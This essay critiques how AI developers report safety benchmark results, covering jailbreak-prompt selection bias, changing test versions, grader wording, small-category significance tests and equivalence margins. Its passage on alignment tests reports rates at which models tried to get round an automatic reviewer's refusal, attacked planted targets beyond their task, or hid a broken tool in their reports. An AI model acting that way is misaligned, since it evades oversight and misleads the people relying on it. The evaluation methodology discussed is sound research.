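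Their other checks come closer to doing that. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that both filtered the questions and took the final test, and it scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. But this is only one pair of models, and Opus 4.1 may be safer for other reasons. Liu and colleagues also checked whether models do better on conversations written by their own family, after adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference, and Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations that a Claude model had written. This is good evidence against an advantage from authorship, though it doesn't test whether filtering the questions affects scores.

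The benchmark's own data would allow a more direct test. A question needed only two refusals to be kept, so the final set should include some questions that GPT-4.1, the GPT model in the filter, refused and some that it answered. If the filter favours models from the same families as those used in it, GPT-5's lead over the three outside models should be larger on the questions that GPT-4.1 refused. A general difference in safety between families would largely cancel out, because the same models are tested on both groups of questions.

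### Which checks would separate selection from improvement

OpenAI could do something similar with its jailbreak prompts by sorting them by the model they were written to defeat. If GPT-5.6 Sol does much worse on prompts written for it than on prompts written for GPT-5.5 Thinking, then prompts work better against the model they were written for, and Astra owes some of its lead to the fact that none were written for it.

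A more complete check is to build a mirror-image set. The same attackers would get the same number of attempts to defeat Astra, and OpenAI would run both models on the prompts that worked. In the example with 1,000 items, a set built from the new model's 50 failures would give the new model 0% and the old model 80%, reversing the original result. If the developer published the scores on both sets, readers could see that neither model was safer. But if Astra is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, the attackers will find far fewer prompts that defeat it, and GPT-5.6 Sol will probably fail many of those too.

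Counting successful attacks over an equal number of attempts is a fair comparison, and OpenAI already runs a similar test. In its multi-turn jailbreak test, attackers adapt to the model they face, and the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 Thinking on a version of this test, though it called the results "directional rather than definitive". In September, OpenAI reported that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training. This is better evidence of real progress than results on the fixed prompts, because the attackers can look for Astra's own weaknesses. However, their strategies came from OpenAI's earlier red-teaming exercises and may work better against older models.

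Other companies' models could serve as a control group, as Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2 did for the Japanese benchmark. If Anthropic and Google models about as old as GPT-5.6 Sol also refused only about a tenth of the high-risk biology prompts, the attacks would be effective in general, and Astra's 97.3% would be impressive. If those models refused 90% of them, the prompts would mostly exploit weaknesses specific to older GPT models, and a high score would mean little more than that Astra doesn't share them.

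## Does re-running the older model make the comparison fair?

When a developer changes a test, it usually runs the older model on the new version too and publishes both scores in one table. This makes the comparison much fairer, because both models answer the same items and the same grader marks their answers. In the two-category example, the re-run lowers the older model's score from 95.2 to 89.5, so the new model's 91.75 correctly appears as a gain.

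A re-run doesn't help if the developer built the test from the old model's failures, since the old model will mostly fail those items again. The comparison can also be unfair because the developer may have updated the old model since its release, and because a change in the test can affect one model more than another. OpenAI has re-run the same models often enough for outsiders to see how large these effects can be.

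### Two versions of the Astra alignment tests

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 with a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model respects restrictions and reports honestly on its work. On 22 September, when it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the card, it ran "slightly updated versions" of five of these tests. The table gives failure rates on two of them at maximum reasoning effort:

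| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 September | GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 September | Astra, both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Attempts on planted targets outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 59.6% | 0% |

OpenAI mentioned the update in the card's change log and named the five tests in the new appendix. It left the original results in place and rescored Astra on the new versions, so readers can compare Astra with GPT-6 Sol on the same tests. But OpenAI's note doesn't explain what it changed in the tests or why.

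Chance could account for both increases. If the runs are independent, a rise from 5% to 7.3% is statistically significant only with about 840 or more runs of each version, and a rise from 55.4% to 59.6% needs about 1,060. OpenAI's text on these tests doesn't give the number of runs, but the percentages suggest it may have been 300. On the new reviewer test, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.3%, GPT-5.6 Luna's 4.3% and the 0.3% rate for the most serious attempts match 22, 13 and 1 out of 300, and the earlier 5% would be 15 out of 300. If OpenAI did use 300 runs, two equally hard versions would differ by 2.3 points or more about a quarter of the time on the reviewer test, and by 4.2 points or more about 30% of the time on the planted targets.

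This calculation treats the two versions as separate random draws of scenarios. If OpenAI kept most of the old scenarios, much of the chance variation would cancel out and a smaller difference could be real.

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra on both versions of the reviewer test, but comparing scores across versions can mislead. GPT-5.6 Luna's 4.3% on the new version looks close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 5% on the old one, although the two models are three points apart on the new version.

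The size of an improvement can change far more than the order of the models. In another of the five tests, the model gets a task that needs web search while the search tool is broken, and it fails if its final message doesn't admit this. On 3 September, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. In a further appendix dated 29 September, it gave rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of about 49. The later figures probably come from the updated test. Both comparisons favour Astra, but Astra's failure rate is so small that a change of a percentage point or two would greatly alter the ratio.

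### One model through four system cards

GPT-5.1 Instant appears in four OpenAI cards between November 2025 and May 2026. In each, OpenAI tested it, or gave a score for it, on the Production Benchmarks:

| GPT-5.1 Instant | November 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit requests | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.656 | 0.907 |
| Violent illicit requests | 0.918 | – | 0.962 | 0.921 |
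| Hate | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.959 | 0.923 (with harassment) |
| Violence, later "gore" | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.844 |
| Sexual content | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Extremism | 0.989 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score for nonviolent illicit requests fell by almost 20 points and then rose by 25. Even if the category had only 50 items, chance would rarely produce a change that large.

The November and December scores match in all ten categories that the two cards share, including some not shown here. Repeated runs would almost certainly have differed somewhere, so OpenAI probably carried the November results over. That is harmless if the test hasn't changed, but it's less clear whether the jailbreak scores are comparable. OpenAI reported 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant on StrongReject in both months, although the December card used a filtered set, which should have lowered the score. Either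 OpenAI had already filtered the set in November, or it compared GPT-5.2 on the filtered set with an older score from the full one. The first explanation is more likely, because gpt-5-thinking scored at least 0.995 in every category in August 2025 but only 0.974 in November. Readers can't confirm it, though, and older models' scores in a new card don't always come from new runs.

In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) compared the new model with its two predecessors. Two months later, OpenAI published scores for the same three models in the GPT-5.5 Instant card:

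| Category | Card | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit requests | March | 0.656 | 0.832 | 0.921 |
| | May | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| Graphic violence, or gore | March | 0.889 | 0.852 | 0.781 |
| | May | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 |

In March, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 26.5 points higher than GPT-5.1 Instant on nonviolent illicit requests. By May, that lead was two points, and GPT-5.3 Instant had fallen behind GPT-5.2 Instant. On graphic violence, GPT-5.3 Instant ranked last of the three models in March and first in May.

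This is a serious problem for the usual remedy of re-running the older model, because both cards already show the three models side by side. OpenAI said in March that the regression on graphic violence had low statistical significance, so the models' order on that test may be due to chance. The 26.5-point lead is harder to attribute to chance, yet it almost disappeared between the two cards.

### Which version of the older model?

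OpenAI compares each new model with the latest versions of its older models. In the web version of the March card, OpenAI (2026) says "latest" means at the time of that launch, and dates the tested version of GPT-5.3 Instant to 26 February.

Comparing a new model with the latest version of the old one shows users what will change when they switch, but not how much the models have changed since the last release. The two comparisons can give opposite results. In August 2026, OpenAI published scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. On sexual content, the version without an update label, presumably the one released in May, scored 0.836, and the June update scored 0.970. The new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914, which was 7.8 points better than the unlabeled version and 5.6 points worse than the June update. OpenAI compared it with the June update and reported a significant decline. Because OpenAI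 published scores for all three versions, readers can make either comparison.

Product names will keep covering several versions of a model. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's online index of system cards, lists two updates to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. If a later card gives a score for "GPT-6 Luna" without a date, the score could be for the original model or either update.

But updates probably don't explain the 25-point rise for GPT-5.1 Instant, because OpenAI would have had to make an old model much less safe by March and then much safer by May. A change in the items or the grader is more plausible.

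### Merged and renamed categories

In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.909 on self-harm requests that express intent and 0.950 on requests for instructions. In December, OpenAI gave a single self-harm score of 0.925. If that is a weighted average of the November results, about 61% of the items in the combined category test intent:

0.61 × 0.909 + 0.39 × 0.950 = 0.925

Even if the model has not changed, a reader would see a gain of 1.6 points when comparing the new score with the old intent score, or a loss of 2.5 points when comparing it with the old instructions score.

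The merger of "harassment" into "hate" in May 2026 should have worked the same way. GPT-5.1 Instant had scored 0.897 on hate and 0.836 on harassment in 2025. Combining those results in any proportion must give a score between the two. The published figure was 0.923, higher than both, so something besides the merger raised it, such as a different grader, different items or an updated model.

Re-running every model on the merged category makes the scores in one table comparable, but the ranking can still depend on what proportion of items the developer takes from each original category. Suppose one model scores 95% on hate and 75% on harassment, and another scores 90% and 82%. With equal numbers of hate and harassment items, the second model leads by one point. If hate makes up 70% of the items, the first leads by 1.4 points.

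Renaming "violence" to "gore" has no such effect. OpenAI wanted to distinguish the category from requests for help with violent acts, which it tests separately. The new name can't explain why GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 0.781 to 0.867 while GPT-5.2 Instant's fell from 0.852 to 0.766. The main risk of the name change is that a reader looking for last year's "violence" score will pick "violent illicit behavior" by mistake.

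### Two changes to HealthBench at once

When OpenAI introduced its length adjustment for HealthBench in May 2026, it also began using an updated implementation of the benchmark. To set the adjustment, it ran several of its models at different verbosity settings to estimate how much longer answers raise the score, then fitted a straight line:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (average length − 2,000) / 500

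GPT-5.3 Instant's answers averaged 1,724 characters, so its raw score of 47.9 rose by about 1.7 points to 49.6. The change of implementation seems to have mattered more:

| HealthBench | December 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026, raw | May 2026, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 48.2 | – | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 47.6 | 55.4 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 54.1 | 47.9 | 49.6 |

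GPT-5.3 Instant's raw score fell by 6.2 points between March and May, partly because its average answer shortened from 2,140 to 1,724 characters. Applying the May formula to the March results removes the effect of length. GPT-5.3 Instant's March score would then be about 53.3 and GPT-5.2 Instant's about 54.8, leaving drops of 3.7 and 4.2 points. The new implementation probably lowered both models' scores by about four points. But it can't explain why GPT-5.3 Instant's answers became a fifth shorter, so OpenAI may also have tested a different version of the model or used different settings.

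GPT-5.2 Instant's score rose from 47.6 in December to 55.4 in March. That rise is larger than either effect, and OpenAI didn't explain it in the March card. The published HealthBench scores show the same model gaining almost eight points in three months and then losing about four.

A shared scoring rule can also suit one model better than another. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol's HealthBench answers averaged 977 characters, shorter than any it had used to calibrate its length adjustment. The adjustment added 6.1 points to GPT-6 Sol's score and cut its deficit against GPT-5.6 Sol from 8.5 points to 3.8. OpenAI applied the same adjustment to both models, but nobody knows whether its linear formula holds for answers that short.

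### How much depends on the grader's instructions

A developer may keep the same items and still change the scores by rewriting the instructions to the model that grades the answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured this effect on HarmBench. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every answer under 12 sets of instructions.

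Zhang told the judge either to examine each claim in the answer separately or to give one overall verdict. The instructions also either gave the judge the role of an expert safety evaluator or used neutral language. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations, all with the same definition of harm. This produced about 28,800 verdicts, of which 4.6% were unusable because the judge's output didn't follow the required format.

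Across 12 sets of instructions, the share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this variation came from wording, since the rate differed by up to 20.1 points among instructions that varied only in phrasing. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across the same 12 sets.

Re-running the older model can't remove differences caused by the judge's instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 10.1 points higher than GPT-4.1's under the instructions most lenient towards DeepSeek V3, and 32.3 points higher under the strictest. The second gap is about three times the first, even though both comparisons are like-for-like, with the same judge marking both models in the same way.

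The effect is probably smaller for most safety tests than these figures suggest. In the copyright category, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between sets of instructions. In the other six categories it varied by 5.4 points or less, and for harassment it didn't vary at all, because the judge found no harmful answers. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it accounts for most of the variation in the average overall rate. People might also reasonably disagree about which copyright answers are harmful, such as a close paraphrase of a song. A developer with a clear policy on such cases should see less variation.

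The rankings were fairly stable. Zhang compared them using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so two sets of instructions disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one pair. Zhang calls this "moderately unstable" because the disagreements were mostly between models with similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under some instructions and less safe under others.

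DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 sets. MiniMax M2 always had the lowest rate or tied for it, but its ranking is less certain than Zhang suggests. In about half of the samples Zhang drew when resampling the requests, the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 depended on the instructions.

Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with the judge's, so the study can't show which instructions were most accurate. It used one benchmark, and the main experiment used one judge. In a supplementary comparison of the same size with three judges, the average tau fell to 0.74. The judges also used different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the judge.

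### Running an old model on both versions

A developer can measure the effect of changing a test by running the same model on the old and new versions. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) did this for a benchmark of office work that mainly tests capability. In its 690 tasks, an AI agent must send emails, book meetings or update customer records in a simulated workplace. A program grades each task by comparing the final state of the databases with the correct one.

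When Styles and Miller returned to the benchmark after two years, they found errors in the tasks and answers. Some prompts displayed "more than" when the program had calculated the answer for "less than". In one task, the expected answer moved a meeting past 6 p.m. although the prompt prohibited this, so the program marked a correct refusal as a failure. Styles and Miller changed the wording or answer of 56 tasks (8%). Including changes to the customer data and grading rules, the corrections affected about 14% of tasks.

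Styles and Miller ran GPT-4, the best model of 2024, on both versions. It completed 49% of the old tasks and 57% of the corrected ones. Eight points is about 55 tasks, so unless luck contributed, GPT-4 must have gone from failing to completing a large share of the 90 to 95 affected tasks. They attribute the rise to a fairer benchmark and tell readers to keep it in mind when comparing results from 2024 and 2026.

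Styles and Miller's own headline shows why the warning is needed. It compares GPT-4's 43% in 2024 with Claude Fable 5's 97.7% in 2026, a rise of almost 55 points. Measured from GPT-4's 57% on the corrected tasks, the rise is about 41 points. Eight points of that 14-point difference come from the corrections. The other six are the difference between GPT-4's original 43% and the 49% it scored when Styles and Miller re-ran it on the old tasks. They don't explain those six points, but they had also replaced the software through which models call tools, which removed many formatting errors.

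The benchmark also records harmful side effects, such as sending an email to the wrong person. These fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 to 1.9% for Claude Fable 5. Styles and Miller don't give GPT-4's rate on the corrected tasks, so the size of the fall on the same tasks is unknown. It is probably still large, because the closely related GPT-4-turbo caused side effects in 22.3% of the corrected tasks.

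Running one model on both versions of a test measures the effect of the change on that model only. Between March and May 2026, OpenAI's scores for nonviolent illicit requests rose by 25.1 points for GPT-5.1 Instant, 11.5 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.6 for GPT-5.3 Instant. If OpenAI had published both scores for only one of these models, a reader who used the difference to convert the other models' scores could have been wrong by more than 20 points. A developer should therefore run several old models on both versions, or keep enough anchor items in the new version to link it to the old one. A re-run also can't correct for leaked test items. The WorkBench tasks have been public since 2024, and Styles and Miller warn that newer models may have seen them in training.

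### Reading one table, and reading across cards

If a developer runs two models on the same version of a test with the same grader, and the gap is too large to be luck, readers can conclude that one model did better on that test. In the May card, OpenAI marked only two of the eight differences between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant as statistically significant, and both were declines. The drop from 0.904 to 0.827 on hate wasn't significant, so even which model did better in that category is uncertain.

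The size of a significant gap is less reliable than its direction, since it depends on the mix of items, the scoring rule and the grader's instructions. Developers could indicate how much the size might vary by reporting results under several sets of grading instructions, as Zhang suggests.

Even when the older model is re-run, readers can't join scores from different cards into a trend. On OpenAI's August hate test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.982 and the re-run GPT-5.5 Instant scored 1.000, so the newer model was 1.8 points lower. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the 0.827 that GPT-5.5 Instant scored in May would instead show a gain of 15.5 points.

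To show a trend, a developer has to put all the models in one table, as the May card does for four generations of Instant models. On nonviolent illicit requests they scored 0.907, 0.947, 0.927 and 0.957, a gain of five points from first to last. The scores OpenAI published when it released each model were 0.853, 0.827, 0.921 and 0.957, a gain of about ten points.

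## What can a small category show about a regression?

A small category can expose a collapse in a model's behaviour, but it will often miss a regression of five or ten points. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card of May 2026, OpenAI put four generations of Instant models in one table. The column headings give each model's version number, and an asterisk marks each category in which the newest model differed significantly from GPT-5.3 Instant:

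| Type of content | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | Last change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.921 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 |
| Hate | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.836 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 |
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703* | −16.4 |
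| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806* | −5.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 |

Six of the eight scores fell. OpenAI called the new model "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to the old one in every category except gore and sexual content. Yet the drop in sexual content, which is marked with an asterisk, is smaller than the unmarked drops in extremism and hate.

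### Counting the items on which two models disagree

OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test, which compares two models item by item. The test excludes items that both models pass or both fail, because they don't show which model is safer. That leaves the losses, which only the old model passes, and the gains, which only the new model passes.

If the models are equally safe, each of these items is as likely to be a loss as a gain. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses the same test and defines the p-value as the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

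A net loss of ten items is strong evidence of a regression if it consists of ten losses and no gains (p = 0.002), but weak evidence if it consists of 25 losses and 15 gains (p = 0.15). A 5-point drop could therefore have an asterisk when an 8-point drop doesn't, either because the categories differ in how many items changed result or because they differ in size. OpenAI's card doesn't give either number.

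Some disagreements would appear even if nobody had changed the model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran one model repeatedly on 25,282 questions, with settings that should in theory produce the same answers every time. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results flipped between right and wrong because of tiny rounding errors in the computation. On a small set with ordinary random sampling, a much larger share can flip. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 had to spot the flaw in each of 18 problems. It gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of them, although the total it rejected barely changed, from nine to eight.

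The McNemar test copes with this kind of noise, since random flips go in both directions. It can't make up for a shortage of disagreements, though. If every disagreement is a loss, the p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)^(number of losses)

Five losses with no gains give p = 0.063, and six losses with no gains give p = 0.031. A category with fewer than six disagreements therefore cannot reach significance at the 5% level.

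A one-sided version, which Kübler and colleagues recommend when the only question is whether a model has got worse, halves these p-values, so five losses would be enough. OpenAI marks "movement" in either direction, so it presumably used the two-sided version.

### Three failures on extremism

GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.943 on extremism, where its predecessor had a perfect score. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of the category, but its May and August scores both suggest 53 items or a multiple of 53. If OpenAI scores each item once, the smallest set that can produce both 0.943 and GPT-5.2 Instant's 0.981 has 53 items. GPT-5.5 Instant would have passed 50 of them and GPT-5.2 Instant 52.

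The next size that fits is 105 items, where a score of 0.943 would mean six failures. Because GPT-5.3 Instant failed nothing, all six would be losses. That would give p = 0.031, and OpenAI should have added an asterisk. Every larger set that fits would produce at least as many losses. So if OpenAI used the 5% level, the missing asterisk is evidence that the category has 53 items rather than a multiple of 53. This inference would fail if OpenAI averaged several responses per item.

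OpenAI was right not to call the fall from 1.000 to 0.943 significant. With 53 items, the fall consists of three losses and no gains. Two equally safe models that disagreed on three items would produce a split this uneven a quarter of the time (p = 0.25).

But the test could easily miss a real regression. If the old model had a perfect score, the new one would have to fail six of the 53 items, scoring 0.887, before OpenAI flagged the drop. Suppose the old model never failed on this kind of request and the new one failed 10% of the time. OpenAI would then flag the change in only about 44% of tests. If the new model's true failure rate were 5.7%, the rate it showed in this test, OpenAI would need about 140 items for an 80% chance of flagging the change.

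Other cards give mixed evidence on whether the drop was real. In April, OpenAI reported that the larger GPT-5.5 model had also fallen on extremism, from 1.000 to 0.925, and described the model as "on par" with its predecessor overall. On 53 items, that would be four losses and no gains (p = 0.125). Seven losses and no gains across the two releases would give p = 0.016 if all seven were independent. They probably aren't independent, because two closely related models are likely to fail the same items.

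But when OpenAI scored both Instant models again in August, GPT-5.3 Instant got 0.943 instead of 1.000, and GPT-5.5 Instant got 0.925. The gap shrank from three items to one. OpenAI may have changed the items, the grader or the models in between, but the older model's score moved by as much as the supposed regression.

### Error bars for 53 items

A model that passes all 53 items may still have a failure rate of several percent. If its true failure rate were 5.5%, it would pass all 53 about one time in 20. At 95% confidence, a perfect score therefore rules out only failure rates above about 5.5%.

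The usual standard error formula hides this, because it gives a margin of zero at a pass rate of 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it on sets with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests with known true pass rates and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller sets.

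They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval asks which true rates are compatible with the observed result, and unlike the usual interval it never goes below 0% or above 100%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and updates on the results. Applied to the extremism scores, on the assumption of 53 items, the three methods give these 95% intervals for the true failure rate:

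| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures (GPT-5.3 Instant) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.8% | 0.05% to 6.6% |
| 3 failures (GPT-5.5 Instant) | −0.6% to 11.9% | 1.9% to 15.4% | 2.1% to 15.4% |

The usual formula treats the first model as certainly perfect and allows the second a negative failure rate. The two better methods almost agree with each other, and their intervals for the two models overlap. (Their upper limits for the perfect score exceed 5.5% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end.)

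Bowyer and colleagues also advise developers to treat the parts of a large benchmark separately, since items from different sub-tasks aren't draws from one population. A developer with 2,000 items in eight categories shouldn't use the margin of error for all 2,000 when discussing one category. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for comparing two models that answer the same questions. It accounts for the pairing, and they provide software for it.

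### What it takes to call two models comparable

OpenAI defines two models as comparable if the test finds no significant difference between them. Using fewer items is therefore the easiest way to make a new model count as comparable to an old one. In a category with five items, the test could never find a significant difference between any two models.

The claim that two models are about equally safe needs an equivalence test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes the steps. Before running the test, the developer declares a margin, the largest difference it would still call "the same". It then calculates an interval for the difference between the models and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. A developer that only wants to rule out a regression can use the one-sided version, called non-inferiority,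 in which only the bad end of the interval has to stay within the margin.

A difference between two scores can be statistically significant and still small enough to treat the scores as equivalent. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, alone and inside "scaffolds" (software that, for example, splits a task among several copies of a model). Two of the three scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. With about 60,000 scored responses, both drops were statistically significant, but they also passed as equivalent under the ±2-point margin he had registered in advance.

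GPT-5.5 Instant's extremism score is the reverse case. The change is not statistically significant, but the data don't establish equivalence either. On 53 items, the 90% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of 0.3, using Newcombe's method for differences between proportions. A 90% interval is the usual choice here because it leaves 5% at each end. OpenAI could have claimed non-inferiority only by treating a 13-point fall as negligible.

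How many items would a tighter claim need? Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning such tests:

items needed = 6.18 × (share of items on which the models disagree) / margin²

The formula assumes that the two models are equally good. On extremism, the models disagreed on three of 53 items, or 5.7%. For a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.057 / 0.02², or about 875 items. For a margin of 5 points, it gives about 140. Singh says these sample sizes give an 80% chance of success in a two-sided equivalence test, but that is true only of the one-sided version. The two-sided test requires both ends of the interval to stay within the margin. With these sample sizes, that happens only about 60% of the time, and reaching 80% takes nearly 40% more items.

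The number of items needed depends on how often the models disagree and hardly at all on how difficult the items are. Singh examined 1,707 public comparisons between language models and compressed copies of them, which use less memory. In the median comparison, the two disagreed on 12% of items. At that rate, a 2-point margin would require 1,855 items. In 145 comparisons the total scores were identical, but in 128 of those the copy passed a different set of items from the original. Successive releases of a chatbot probably differ more than a model and its compressed copy do.

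Developers rarely do any of this. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical margin declared in advance.

Choosing the margin is a judgment about harm, and a wide margin makes equivalence easy to claim. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allows a difference of ±10 points between the two languages. Four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points and still counted as equivalent. Ten points may be reasonable for puzzles, but on extremism, a model could go from never failing to failing one request in ten and still count as equivalent.

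A developer that doesn't want to defend a particular margin can report the smallest one its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a test of whether models can describe their own computation. For GPT-5.5 Instant on extremism, that margin would be about 13 points. Readers could then decide whether "comparable" is a fair description.

### Small declines over several releases

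OpenAI tests each new Instant model only against the one before it, so a series of small declines can add up to a large one without OpenAI flagging any of them. On sexual content involving minors, the four models scored 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810, which means the failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19%. OpenAI didn't flag the last decline, from 0.845 to 0.810.

The size of this category is unknown, so whether the whole decline is significant can't be calculated from the card. But an invented example with similar scores shows how the problem arises. Suppose the category has 100 items, and the four models pass 92, 91, 84 and 81 of them:

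| Comparison | Losses | Gains | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model to second | 5 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Second to third | 11 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Third to fourth | 9 | 6 | 0.61 |
| First to fourth | 15 | 4 | 0.02 |

The fall from the first model to the last is significant, even though no change between consecutive releases is. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it would report three comparable releases in a row.

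Equivalence tests alone can miss a gradual decline. If each of four releases is almost 2 points worse than the one before, each can pass a test with a 2-point margin, even though the last is nearly 8 points below the starting model. A developer can catch this by comparing every new model with its predecessor and with a fixed reference, such as the model in service when the developer last judged the category good enough. OpenAI already had the item-level results to do this for the May table, because it had scored all four models.

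In the August table, the version of GPT-5.5 Instant without an update label scored 0.829 on sexual content involving minors and the May update scored 0.991, so the first update seems to have reversed the decline. Scores then fell to 0.939 for the June update and 0.922 for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol only with the June update and found no significant difference, but the failure rate had risen from 0.9% for the May update to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

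Such a trend may be noise, because someone who scans eight categories and picks the one that fell most steadily will sometimes find a pattern by chance. A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of categories searched, which in the example turns 0.02 into about 0.15. A reference model chosen in advance for every category would at least stop readers from choosing the starting point after seeing the scores.

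### False alarms across eight categories

Running several tests also makes false alarms more likely. If the new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and each of eight independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The May card also compares the models on four kinds of image input and three kinds of simulated conversation. Counting these as well, there are 15 tests, and the chance rises to 54% under the same assumptions.

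These figures are upper estimates for OpenAI's method. In an exact test on a small category, the chance of a false alarm is usually well below 5%, and zero with fewer than six disagreements. The small categories in the table are therefore unlikely to produce false alarms, but for the same reason they are likely to miss regressions.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of eight categories needs a p-value below 0.00625. The drop in the gore score would probably still be significant. All four gore scores are consistent with a set of 128 items, on which failures rose from 17 to 38. If the two models had no failures in common, p would be about 0.007, just above that threshold, but it gets smaller the more failures they share. For sexual content, the card doesn't give enough information to tell.

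The correction makes the test even less sensitive in small categories. On extremism, a new model would need nine losses instead of six, so its score would have to fall from 1.000 to 0.830 before OpenAI flagged it. This is a poor trade for a safety test, because a missed regression reaches users, while a false alarm requires only some extra checking. It would be better to keep the 5% level and treat each asterisk as a reason to retest the category on fresh items.

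Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine categories into one result. The first pools all the losses and gains as if they came from a single test, which works best when a model has become slightly worse at everything. The second compares the largest drop in any category with the largest drop that chance would produce across that many categories, which suits a model that has become much worse at one thing. The third, Fisher's method, combines the separate p-values and falls between the other two. On about 20,000 questions, the pooled test detected an accuracy drop of only 0.3 points.

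A pooled test would be useful for GPT-5.5 Instant. Its scores fell by an average of 4.4 points across the eight categories, and by 2.3 points across the six that OpenAI called comparable. Taken together, the changes in those six might or might not be a significant regression, and testing this requires the item-level results.

### Margins of a tenth of a point

For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic took a different approach. In Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the main results on single requests are overall rates with margins of error:

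| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 97.27% ± 0.43 | 98.76% ± 0.29 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.05% ± 0.07 | 0.08% ± 0.09 |

The tables don't give the number of prompts. If the margins are 95% margins and the responses are independent, the first row implies about 5,500 responses per model, half of them with extended thinking. That total is roughly 100 times the likely size of OpenAI's extremism category.

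With that many responses, the 1.5-point improvement on harmful requests is well outside the margin of error for the difference, which is about 0.5 points even without pairing the results. On harmless requests, Anthropic described the two models as "comparable", the same word OpenAI used, and here the data support it. The difference is 0.03 points, give or take about 0.11, so the models would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 points.

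The refusal margins have the flaw that Bowyer and colleagues describe. Each margin is larger than its refusal rate, so the interval includes negative rates. A Wilson interval would fix this. Even thousands of responses count as a small sample when only a handful are refusals.

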